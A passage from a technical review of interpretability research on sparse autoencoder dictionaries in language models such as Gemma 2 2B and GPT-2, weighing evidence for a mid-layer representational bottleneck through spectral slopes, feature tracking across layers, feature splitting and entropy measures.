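| Layer 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 | 17% | 97 |

The last column uses the same formula as the effective number of directions in the plane, but the maximum here is 100 instead of 2. The middle layer still scores 86, so the difference in shape is real but mild. In *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), which applies the same law to neural network activations, an $\alpha$ of up to about 1 usually suggests a dense encoding, spread over many directions. All three layers have an $\alpha$ well below 1.

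The slopes are based on only the first 100 components, or 4% of the 2,304 directions. If each layer's power law continued through all 2,304, these 100 would hold roughly 9% of the dictionary's variance at layer 0 and 18% at layer 12, so most of the variance would lie in the remaining components.

Li and colleagues wrote that the steep slope at layer 12 "may hint" at a bottleneck, "perhaps optimizing for more efficient representation of high-level abstractions". They did not test whether the features at layer 12 were more abstract than those at layer 0, and they closed the paper by saying they had not explained why the structure forms.

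### Volume and clustering

Li and colleagues computed two more numbers from the same 100 components. The first is the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues, which measures the volume of the cloud. According to a caption in the version of their paper published in the journal *Entropy* in March 2025, the slope and the log-determinant both peak in intermediate layers.

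A larger volume is consistent with a steeper slope, even though it sounds like the opposite of compression. Every dictionary vector has length 1, so the total variance can hardly change. For example, one three-dimensional cloud might have variances of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and another 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The product of all three variances is 0.037 for the even cloud and 0.020 for the uneven one, so the uneven cloud has the smaller volume. If only the two largest variances are multiplied, the products are 0.11 and 0.20, and the uneven cloud seems bigger. Keeping only 100 of 2,304 directions can have the same effect. However, the log-determinant is computed from the same eigenvalues as the slope, so it is not independent evidence for a bottleneck.

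The other number describes how clumpy the cloud is. Li and colleagues estimated the entropy $H$ of the distribution behind the points from the distance between each point and one of its nearest neighbours. Short distances mean low entropy. They then compared $H$ with the entropy of a Gaussian cloud, a smooth cloud that has the highest entropy possible for its covariance matrix:

$$H_{\text{gauss}} = \frac{n}{2}\,(1 + \ln 2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln \lambda_k$$

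Here $n$ is 100. They defined clustering entropy as $H_{\text{gauss}} - H$, so a clumpier cloud has a higher value. But they reported that the middle layers are especially strongly clustered and have reduced clustering entropy, which is contradictory under this definition. The journal version keeps both statements and adds that they agree. The simplest explanation is that the plotted curve shows $H$ itself, which would be lower for a clumpier cloud.

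Both versions of the paper also print the formula without the ½ before the sum. If the code omits it too, the result is the intended measure plus half the log-determinant, so changes in volume would look like changes in clustering. Li and colleagues point readers to their code, which should settle both questions. Until somebody reports what the code computes, the clustering result is weak evidence about the middle layers.

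### Whether the shape belongs to the model

The slope describes an SAE's dictionary, so it is evidence about a bottleneck in the language model only if the dictionary reflects how the model uses its activation space. This is doubtful for several reasons.

Each feature is one point in the cloud, however often the model uses it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked the features of a Gemma Scope SAE of this size by how often they fire and found a power law with an exponent of −0.74 between the 100th and the 10,000th. The 100th feature fires about 30 times as often as the 10,000th. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the average squared activation of each feature in SAEs for the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. Over the middle of the range,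 it fell with rank as a power law with an exponent between −1.03 and −1.27. If the exponent were −1 for all 16,384 features, the top tenth would account for about 78% of the total. The rest would account for only about 22% but make up nine tenths of the points in the cloud, so rare features largely determine its shape.

Li and colleagues compared the dictionary with the model's raw activations and found a much slower decay in the activations. This is a problem for the bottleneck account, because the model passes its activations on to later layers. If it compressed its information into fewer principal components, the compression should appear first in those activations.

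However, the slope can be gentle even when one direction holds most of the activation variance. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction holds 78% of the variance in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. If the next 99 directions shared the other 22% equally, the same regression would give a slope of −0.25, about the same as for the dictionary at layer 0. But the first ten directions would hold 80% of the variance, compared with 16% at layer 0.

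The dominant direction comes from massive activations at a few token positions, so its size can depend on which positions a researcher includes. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the dominant direction's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A different choice of positions could explain why Li and colleagues describe the activations of Gemma 2 2B so differently. In either case, the model's activations and the SAE's dictionary have different shapes, and the dictionary's slope does not measure how the model itself uses space.

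Training an SAE differently can also change its dictionary a great deal, even on the same model. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle of GPT-2, allowing each SAE to use at most 64 features at a time. When they added a penalty on the size of the feature values, the number of features that leaned slightly towards the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307, out of about 3,000. The average number of active features and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction both changed by less than 1%. Two dictionaries with differently arranged vectors can therefore describe the same activations about equally well.

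Training an SAE twice with identical settings gives different features. Across ten models, Delisle and Tan found that between 44% and 68% of a dictionary's features had a close match in a second run started from different random values. They also cite evidence that the subspaces these features span largely recur, so a spectrum may be more stable than the individual vectors. Li and colleagues report one slope per layer, without repeated runs to show how much it varies by chance.

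Each layer in their comparison has its own SAE, and these SAEs can differ in sparsity and quality as well as depth. Gemma Scope offers SAEs at several levels of sparsity for the same layer. At layer 12, Li and colleagues used one with an average of 41 active features to find groups and another with 176 for a different test. When they describe the slopes, they do not report the sparsity at each layer or show that the pattern holds at other sparsities. *SAEBench* (2025) scored Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 and found substantial differences between layers of the same model, with the best layer depending on the test. Some of the change in slope could therefore come from differences in how well an SAE of fixed size suits each layer.

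### Other reasons for a steep spectrum

A smaller set of abstract concepts might produce a steep spectrum, but so might many specific features that belong to the same topic. Li and colleagues found this kind of grouping at layer 12. If a thousand features for code all point slightly towards a common "code" direction, the variance along that direction increases, but the model still has a thousand features for code. The weaker grouping at layer 0 is consistent with its gentler slope. If this explanation is right, the middle layer has grouped its features by subject, which may well be a form of abstraction, without reducing their number.

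An SAE can also use many vectors to represent one property. Some properties, such as the day of the week, may be spread around a circle instead of along a single direction. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the SAEs kept lowering their loss by covering the circle with more vectors, each active on a shorter arc. This put dozens of vectors in the same plane. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra vectors. In the layer-12 SAEs of Gemma Scope, dictionary vectors were closer to their nearest neighbours than random vectors would be, but only a small fraction were almost identical. In one SAE, Michaud and colleagues checked the features with nearly identical neighbours and found that none of those neighbours fired in over 250 million tokens.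 These unused vectors are left over from training, but they still count as points in the cloud.

The most suggestive alternative, also from layer 12, is in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. Deng, Jin and colleagues argue there that part of the residual stream is dense, meaning that it is in use on most tokens and does not break up into rarely active features. When they gave an SAE a 24-dimensional side channel to absorb this part, the number of features active on a large share of tokens fell by up to 84%. Removing the absorbed component from the model raised its prediction error by a factor of 7.5, while removing the 787 SAE features most closely aligned with it raised the error by a factor of only 2.9. They conclude that an ordinary SAE stores this component redundantly, in many features at once. That redundancy could make a dictionary's spectrum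 steeper.

Their result partly supports the bottleneck account. Removing the 24-dimensional component reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the subject of exam questions from 98.7% to chance. A small number of directions at mid-depth therefore carries topic information that this classifier cannot get from the rest of the layer. But the layer also has thousands of other directions, and evidence from one layer cannot show that the component is more compact or more abstract there than at other layers.

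### Repeating the measurement

Peter and Søgaard repeated the power-law fit on their own SAEs, trained on 50 million tokens with dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 vectors. They found slopes between −0.54 and −0.72 for the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, all steeper than the slope Li and colleagues found at layer 12. If the slope mainly reflects depth, it should be much flatter at an early layer.

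The range of the fit may explain much of this gap. Li and colleagues used only the first 100 eigenvalues, while Peter and Søgaard do not describe a cut-off. For 16,384 random vectors, a line through all 2,304 eigenvalues has a slope of about −0.33, but a line through the first 100 has a slope of about −0.03. Using four times as many vectors roughly halves the slope, which may partly explain why Peter and Søgaard found slightly gentler slopes in larger dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) avoids a similar problem by comparing equal numbers of vectors when it measures how many directions parts of a dictionary use. Li and colleagues kept the dictionary size and fitting range constant, so their comparison between layers is more reliable than any single slope. However, it covers only one model, and Peter and Søgaard looked at only one layer.

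The nearest thing to a test on several models uses a different statistic. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, analysed 24 public SAE dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from the MLPs of another model. They calculated the leverage $h_i$ of each dictionary vector $d_i$, which is high when few other vectors lie in similar directions. From the leverages they calculated a ratio $R$:

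$$h_i = d_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_j d_j d_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} d_i, \qquad R = \frac{n}{M(M-n)}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{h_i} - M\Big)$$

The dictionary has $M$ vectors in $n$ dimensions, and their leverages always add up to $n$. If the leverages are all equal, $R$ is 1, its lowest possible value, which means that a linear readout of one feature picks up as little interference from the others as the size of the dictionary allows.

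If all the eigenvalues are equal, vectors of length 1 all have the same leverage, so an $R$ above 1 rules out a flat spectrum. But an $R$ of 1 does not prove that the spectrum is flat. The vectors (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6) all have a leverage of 0.5, so their $R$ is 1, although 64% of their variance lies along the horizontal axis.

All 40 matrices had a higher ratio than random vectors of the same number and dimension. In the three sets of SAEs for Qwen models, the ratio was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the last layer sampled. In Qwen3-8B, for example, $R$ was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer. The other two models that Borobia and colleagues compared by depth did not follow this pattern. The lowest value was at layer 3 in SmolLM2-135M and at the second-to-last layer in LFM2.5-350M, the source of the MLP matrices. These results give some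 support outside Gemma to Li and colleagues' finding that the middle layers have an unusual geometry, but the pattern does not seem to hold for all models.

Borobia and colleagues also had a control that the original work lacked. The research group EleutherAI had trained SAEs by the same method on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. In all ten layers compared, the trained model's dictionary had the higher ratio. The untrained model's ratios were between 1.004 and 1.007 and hardly changed with depth. So the uneven leverage came from something SmolLM2 had learned, not from SAE training alone. This supports treating a dictionary's shape as information about the model, though the evidence comes from one pair of models. The comparison doesn't test the power law itself, because a ratio close to 1 is compatible with a steep spectrum. Features that never fire also affect the leverages,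 and Borobia and colleagues lacked the activation data to exclude them.

Untrained controls matter because other measures have failed to separate learned structure from accidental structure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports one such failure. Random dictionaries are another useful baseline. Korznikov and colleagues built some that were spread evenly over all directions and others drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the covariance of real activations. The second kind would have roughly the same spectrum as the activations without containing any learned features. The researchers used these dictionaries to test how well SAEs perform, at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, but did not compare spectra. If a trained dictionary's spectrum were no steeper than that of the second kind, its slope would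 add nothing to what the activations already show.

No published work appears to repeat the layer-by-layer slope measurements on Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, or on Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers using Llama Scope would first have to scale every dictionary vector to length 1. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured 40 of its vectors at layer 15 and found lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. Without this scaling, the longest of these would count about six times as much as the shortest, because variance grows with the square of length, and the slope would partly measure the vectors' lengths instead of their directions.

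## Tracking features from layer to layer

The bottleneck account predicts that token features merge into concept features by about the middle layers and split again before the output. A dictionary's spectrum describes only one layer, so a steeper slope at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B cannot show where that layer's features came from.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun and colleagues made an early attempt to sort features by depth. They trained a single dictionary on vectors from all the layers of BERT, a masked language model, which let them compare how strongly each layer used each feature. They sorted the features into three levels, with individual words at the lowest, patterns within a sentence at the next, and long-range dependencies at the highest.

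This order fits the idea that a model starts with words and moves to more abstract features. But a feature for a long-range dependency may well change when the wording changes, so it is not necessarily an abstract concept. The order also doesn't show that the features in higher layers are made of those in lower layers.

### Matching features between layers

Later studies mostly use a separate SAE for each layer. Each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at layer 5 has no particular connection to feature 500 at layer 6, and researchers need a way to match features across layers.

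One way to track a feature across layers is to compare the directions of its dictionary vectors. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a feature that a layer doesn't change should keep roughly the same direction. The cosine similarity of two dictionary vectors of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given vector would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it, so a similarity of 0.4 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

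This is the method of Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. For feature $i$ in one dictionary, $A$, they take the most similar feature $j$ in another dictionary, $B$:

$$j = \arg\max_k \; d_i^{(A)} \cdot d_k^{(B)}$$

Laptev and colleagues built on work by Balagansky et al. (2024), who paired two layers' features one to one to minimize the total squared distance between partners. According to Laptev and colleagues, that work found that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. A one-to-one pairing cannot show merging because it gives every feature exactly one partner. Laptev and colleagues instead match each later feature to its closest predecessor, and several later features can share the same match. Their method can therefore show one feature splitting into several,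 but if two features merged into one, it would record only the closer of the two.

Researchers can also compare when features fire. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and compared each feature's activity with that of every feature in the next layer. They used Pearson correlation and two directional measures, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the later feature's firings in which the earlier feature also fired. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings in which the later one also fired. If two earlier features each have a necessity of 0.999 for the same later feature, both fired in at least 99.8% of its firings, so the later feature behaves much like an AND gate. Two earlier features that each have a sufficiency of 0.999 for the same later feature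 suggest an OR gate.

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. Lindsey et al. proposed it in 2024 as an SAE that reads several layers at once. It computes one list of feature values $f$ from all of them and reconstructs each layer $\ell$ from that list:

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{enc}^{(\ell)} x^{(\ell)} + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(\ell)} = b_{dec}^{(\ell)} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(\ell)}$$

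Feature $i$ has its own dictionary vector at each layer, so its direction can change between layers, and the vector's length shows how much the feature contributes at that layer. But the value $f_i$ is the same at every layer. As Laptev and colleagues point out, features persist in a crosscoder by design. This makes a feature easier to trace, but it also makes a crosscoder poor evidence of how many features persist in the model itself.

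A strict similarity threshold makes merging hard to detect. Suppose $n$ token features, whose vectors are at right angles to each other, merge into one concept feature whose vector is an equal mix of theirs. The concept feature's cosine similarity with each token feature is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.32 for ten. Its correlation with each is also about $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the token features are equally rare and never fire together, and the concept feature fires whenever one of them does. With a threshold of 0.95, a merger would therefore look like several features disappearing and an unrelated one appearing.

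### What persists and what disappears

Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some feature in the next layer, and as disappearing if it did not. They counted a feature as appearing if it had no such correlation with any feature in the previous layer. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers.

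Some features persisted through several layers. One that responded to the word "panic" had a close counterpart in every layer from 0 to 6, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The language model GPT-3.5 labeled the counterpart at layer 2 as the word "panic" and the one at layer 4 as a sense of urgency or crisis. The feature was firing on almost exactly the same tokens at both layers, but someone who read only the labels might conclude that it had become more abstract.

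The vanished features might still have been present in the part of the next layer that its SAE failed to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues checked this by comparing the strength of each vanished feature with the amount of its direction in the next SAE's reconstruction error. They found no sign of the vanished features there, and suggest that the features had split or merged.

Balcells and colleagues found features that combined. A feature for the Baltic region and another for place names, especially in Estonia, acted like the inputs of an AND gate for a layer-2 feature that responded to mentions of Estonia. Features for organizations with "Life" in their name and for terms like "Half-Life" acted like the inputs of an OR gate for a general feature for the word "Life". All four gates that they describe in detail are in the first three layers, and each produces a feature for a particular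 word or name. These combinations are closer to identifying a word than to forming an abstract concept.

Some features became more specific deeper in the model. A layer-2 feature responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responded only to evidence in court. A layer-5 feature for the word "special" led to a layer-7 feature for its use in law enforcement titles. The bottleneck account predicts that features become more general up to the middle of the model. These examples, from layers between about 15% and 60% of the model's depth, show that features can also narrow in that range, but a few chosen examples cannot establish which direction is more common.

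Laptev and colleagues traced where features come from. They used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 features, and trained their own SAEs for the attention output. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they found the closest feature in the residual stream before that layer, in the output of its MLP and in the output of its attention heads. They sampled 1,250 tokens from each of four collections (web pages, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and recorded which of these three predecessors fired along with the feature. If only the residual stream predecessor fired, the feature had probably been there before the layer, and if only the MLP predecessor fired, the MLP had probably created it.

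They describe three ranges of layers. From layer 0 to layer 5, many features had no active predecessor, and from layer 6 to layer 15 the mix of feature origins was fairly stable. From layer 16 the share of features that came only from the residual stream rose, and after layer 18 the share that came only from the MLP fell, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features. The model's midpoint falls inside the stable range. If token features turned into concepts in the middle, one might expect more processing there than on either side.

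The matched features were causally linked to some extent. At layers 6, 12 and 18, Laptev and colleagues found that removing a feature's closest predecessor switched the feature off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. In GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues found only a weak relation between a pair's correlation and the effect of removing the earlier feature.

The two studies seem to disagree about the later layers, where Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover and Laptev and colleagues found the fewest new features. They used different models and different ways of counting. Balcells and colleagues required a near-perfect match and counted every feature in the dictionary once, so rare features dominate their count. Laptev and colleagues required only that a feature's best match be active on the same token, and they counted the feature each time it fired,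 so common features dominate their count. Both results could hold in one model if its common features persisted from layer to layer while its rare ones changed.

Neither study compares its figures with a baseline in which nothing changes between layers. Delisle and Tan found that retraining an SAE on the same layer changes many of its features, so a large share would seem to disappear even if the second layer were an exact copy of the first. They used a different matching rule, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from the turnover in GPT-2, but much of that turnover could come from training SAEs separately. The rise in turnover towards the later layers is harder to explain this way, unless retraining also changes more features there.

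Researchers have seen features for tokens become features for concepts during training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) tracks features by number across SAEs for successive training checkpoints of a model. It calls a feature concept-level if it responds to a range of tokens related to a broader concept. Some token-level features persisted across checkpoints, while others broadened into concept-level ones. The statistics come from 256 features, and classifying them involves interpretation, as the paper acknowledges. These results don't show whether a finished model turns token-level features into concept-level ones from layer to layer as it processes a sentence.

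### Counting the features in use

Counting features doesn't require matching them between layers. Bereska and colleagues calculated the effective number of features, $F$, in Pythia-70M, using existing SAEs for each part of each layer. $F$ rises early, falls through the middle layers and then partly recovers. It is highest in the MLPs, lower in the residual stream and lowest in attention. They give two conflicting values for $F$ at the MLP where it peaks, both far below the number of SAE features that fired at least once there, about 21,000. They also describe the peak as 20 times the number of neurons, which fits the higher value.

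The fall in $F$ through the middle layers comes closer than anything else in this literature to the pattern the bottleneck account predicts for features. But $F$ can fall without any features merging. Four features with equal shares of the activation give an $F$ of 4. If one feature's share rises to 70% and the other three fall to 10% each, $F$ drops to about 2.6, even though all four features are still active and respond to the same things as before.

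$F$ also depends on how the SAE was trained. Bereska and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on an artificial task, with dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. When the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or higher, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept growing, because the SAE kept splitting single features into finer pieces. They conclude that absolute counts are unreliable but that comparisons under identical settings are valid. Identical settings may not be enough for comparing layers, since the same penalty could have more effect where activations are small.

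They note that the pattern resembles results on intrinsic dimension, which peaks in the early-middle layers of some networks. In a model with only six layers, it is hard to tell whether an early peak followed by a decline is evidence of a bottleneck in the middle layers or of a high-dimensional phase just before them.

### Whether the effects of features add up

If middle layers held a cleaner set of concepts, one might expect features to act more independently there. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well the separate effects of features predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they removed different subsets of the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and measured how the model's output changed. They then modeled the change as a sum of fixed effects, one per feature, and calculated the share of the variation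 that this sum left unexplained.

If a model gives the right answer only when two features are both present, its response is 1 with both features and 0 for the other three subsets, which gives a variance of 3/16. The best-fitting sum of the features' separate effects leaves a variance of 1/16 unexplained, or one third of the total. If each feature instead added 1/2 to the response, the unexplained share would be zero.

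Ma and colleagues studied three tasks across the layers of three models: copying text, recalling facts, and completing sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, the unexplained share was lower at the last layer they sampled than at the first. On its face, this suggests that features become more independent with depth.

Their control suggests that part of the trend arises simply because less computation remains after a deeper layer, which leaves fewer chances for features to interact. If everything after a layer amounted to multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a constant, the effects would add up perfectly for any choice of directions. In the control, they replaced the 16 features with random mixtures that cover the same directions and have the same total. With three features $a$, $b$ and $c$, for instance, one mixture would be $\tfrac{2}{3}b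 + \tfrac{2}{3}c - \tfrac{1}{3}a$, and the other two would follow the same pattern, so that all three still add up to $a + b + c$. These mixtures have no meaning of their own, yet their unexplained share also fell with depth in eight of nine combinations.

SAE features still had a lower unexplained share than the random mixtures in all 33 comparisons of model, task and layer. In a separate test of whether models make verbs agree with their subjects, the median unexplained share at layer 24 of Mistral 7B was 0.02 for SAE features and 0.12 for random mixtures. SAE directions therefore have some basis in how the model computes at every depth tested. This does not show that features merge, and the reported trend is a decline towards the output rather than a turning point in the middle.

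### Features that split

Claims that features merge assume that features are distinct units that still exist after merging, as atoms do in a molecule. It isn't clear that SAE features are like this, because when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same layer, a single feature often splits into several more specific ones.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of different sizes on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and looked for features that respond to inputs beginning with "a". The table shows how often each feature fired on inputs with four different beginnings.

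| Dictionary size | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ah" | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
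| 131,072 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

The smallest dictionary has one feature for the whole family. In the dictionary of 2,048, "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own features, and the general "a" feature misses most of the inputs they cover, including three quarters of the "ab" inputs, so its label is misleading. This failure is called absorption. The vector for "ab" contains some of the general "a" direction (a weight of 0.36, compared with 0.85 for "ab" itself), so the SAE can represent an "ab" input with one feature instead of two. Training encourages this because it penalizes or limits the number of active features. In the largest dictionary, the general feature returns alongside the specific ones.

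The same example shows how features could appear to merge between layers when they haven't. Suppose a researcher had the dictionary of 2,048 for one layer and the dictionary of 512 for the next. If the underlying directions are at right angles, as they nearly are in the largest dictionary, the "a" feature in the dictionary of 512 has a cosine similarity of about 0.84 with the earlier "a" feature, 0.40 with "ab", 0.34 with "ap" and 0.41 with "as". The four earlier features would seem to merge into one more general feature, even though both dictionaries describe the same vectors from the same model. If the order of the dictionaries were reversed, the general feature would seem to split.

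Comparisons between layers usually keep the dictionary size fixed, but this does not remove the problem. If a layer represents more features, its SAE has fewer dictionary entries for each family, so it is more likely to use one feature where another layer's SAE uses four. Apparent merging in the middle layers could then mean that they hold more features than the other layers, which is the opposite of the bottleneck account.

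### Whether any dictionary is atomic

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that SAEs do not provide a unique and complete list of features that have no simpler parts. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 vectors, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked that feature's information, whereas a worse reconstruction means the information was already there and is now counted twice.

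Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. So the smallest dictionary was incomplete, and its errors were larger on text that contained the features it lacked. Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one, as if they were combinations of them.

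Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, and describing a blue square takes two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, although "blue square" is less basic than "blue" or "square".

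To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE whose inputs are the dictionary vectors of another SAE. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 vectors. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance of the dictionary vectors, so the decomposition is far from complete.

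The Einstein feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, two thirds of the way through the model, combines his profession and country with the first letter of his name. The rugby feature also includes a part for words starting with "R". If middle layers replaced spelling details with concepts, these first-letter parts should have faded by then.

Some researchers have responded by building a hierarchy into the SAE. A Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann et al., 2025) contains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest has room only for general features, so a larger dictionary cannot absorb "a" into "ab" and "ap" without making the smallest one worse at reconstruction. Tree SAE (Cao et al., 2026) arranges features in a tree instead. These designs can protect general features from splitting, but their levels partly reflect the designer's choices, so these designs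 cannot show whether the model has natural units.

Peng and colleagues defend the idea of atoms more directly. They assume that each vector is a sum of at most $K$ features out of a much larger number $M$, and that the features occur in all combinations and with independently varying strengths. They then prove that any dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must sometimes use at least $K$ features at once, and that a dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least $2K$. Under these assumptions, the atoms are unique.

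The result for the blue square depends on the assumption about strengths. If "blue" and "square" always appear with equal strength, one combined vector can replace both and the dictionary of nine works perfectly. If a shape can be slightly blue but clearly square, the combined vector points in the wrong direction and the SAE has to correct it with another feature. The disagreement between Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues is therefore partly about how features vary in real models, which we can't learn from the proof or the coloured shapes.

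A second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. It says that a dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the atom occurs, the sum covers all atoms rarer than the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. A larger dictionary should therefore recover more atoms, starting with the most common. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary of size 16,384 is guaranteed to recover only about 128 atoms, up to a constant factor. If frequency falls more slowly than 1 divided by the rank, as Michaud and colleagues found for features in Gemma Scope, even this estimate does not apply. Peng and colleagues report that, in simulations, SAEs recover far more atoms than guaranteed.

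They also tested the theory on two embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in all five larger ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero. These results are evidence against the view that each larger dictionary produces a new set of features. They are less conclusive about whether the features are atoms, since 30% did not persist, and a feature can recur in many dictionaries because it is useful for compression, even if it has parts.

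In this theory, splitting is a problem in medium-sized dictionaries, as in the table, and comes partly from allowing too few active features. When Peng and colleagues allowed smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared. The number of active features may also explain part of the conflict with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 dictionaries all averaged between 35 and 44 active features per token, even though the largest was 128 times the size of the smallest, while Peng and colleagues mostly allowed more active features in larger dictionaries, from 32 up to 128.

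The only evidence for the theory so far comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing it next on the residual stream. Even if atoms exist there, a dictionary of 16,384 entries would contain a mixture of atoms and combinations, and the mixture could change from layer to layer. To show that atoms merge with depth, researchers would need to find the same pattern across several dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training runs at each layer. Balcells and colleagues used one SAE per layer, and Laptev and colleagues used one dictionary size in their main experiments. With Gemma Scope, researchers could run much of this check for some layers without training new SAEs.

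## The fall in entropy at mid-depth and what causes it

Any count of features depends on the dictionary. Matrix-based entropy avoids this problem because it uses only the model's own activations, one prompt at a time. For a prompt at a given layer, write the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. The squared singular values of $X$, written $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$, are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between every pair of tokens. They add up to the total squared length of all the vectors. Matrix-based entropy turns them into shares of that total:

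$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The result is in bits, and $2^H$ is an effective number of directions. The formula is nearly the same as the one used earlier for a cloud of points, but it does not subtract the average vector first, so a vector's full length counts, not just its distance from the average.

Two tokens in a plane are enough to show what can lower the entropy:

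| Token vectors | Squared singular values | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 50% and 50% | 1 bit |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 1.8 and 0.2 | 90% and 10% | 0.47 bits |
| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 100 and 1 | 99% and 1% | 0.08 bits |

The tokens in the second row point in similar directions, as they might if a model gave related words related vectors. Those in the third row are at right angles, as in the first, but one is ten times as long as the other. The third pair has the lowest entropy, although its tokens are no more alike than those in the first.

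### The valley and the training objective

Skean and colleagues calculated this entropy at every layer for passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the decoder-only Pythia-410M, entropy dropped sharply at intermediate layers and then recovered, forming the compression valley. In BERT, the masked language model, it stayed high throughout. Mamba 370M is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Its curve was much flatter than Pythia's.

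Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the fall in entropy at mid-depth was greater in the larger models. It also grew during training, while the first layers changed little after the early steps.

Skean and colleagues found a similar contrast among five image models. Only AIM is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts the patches of an image in sequence, as a language model predicts tokens. The others learn from labelled images, hidden patches or altered copies of the same picture. Only AIM had a valley, so the researchers attribute it to autoregressive training rather than to anything special about text.

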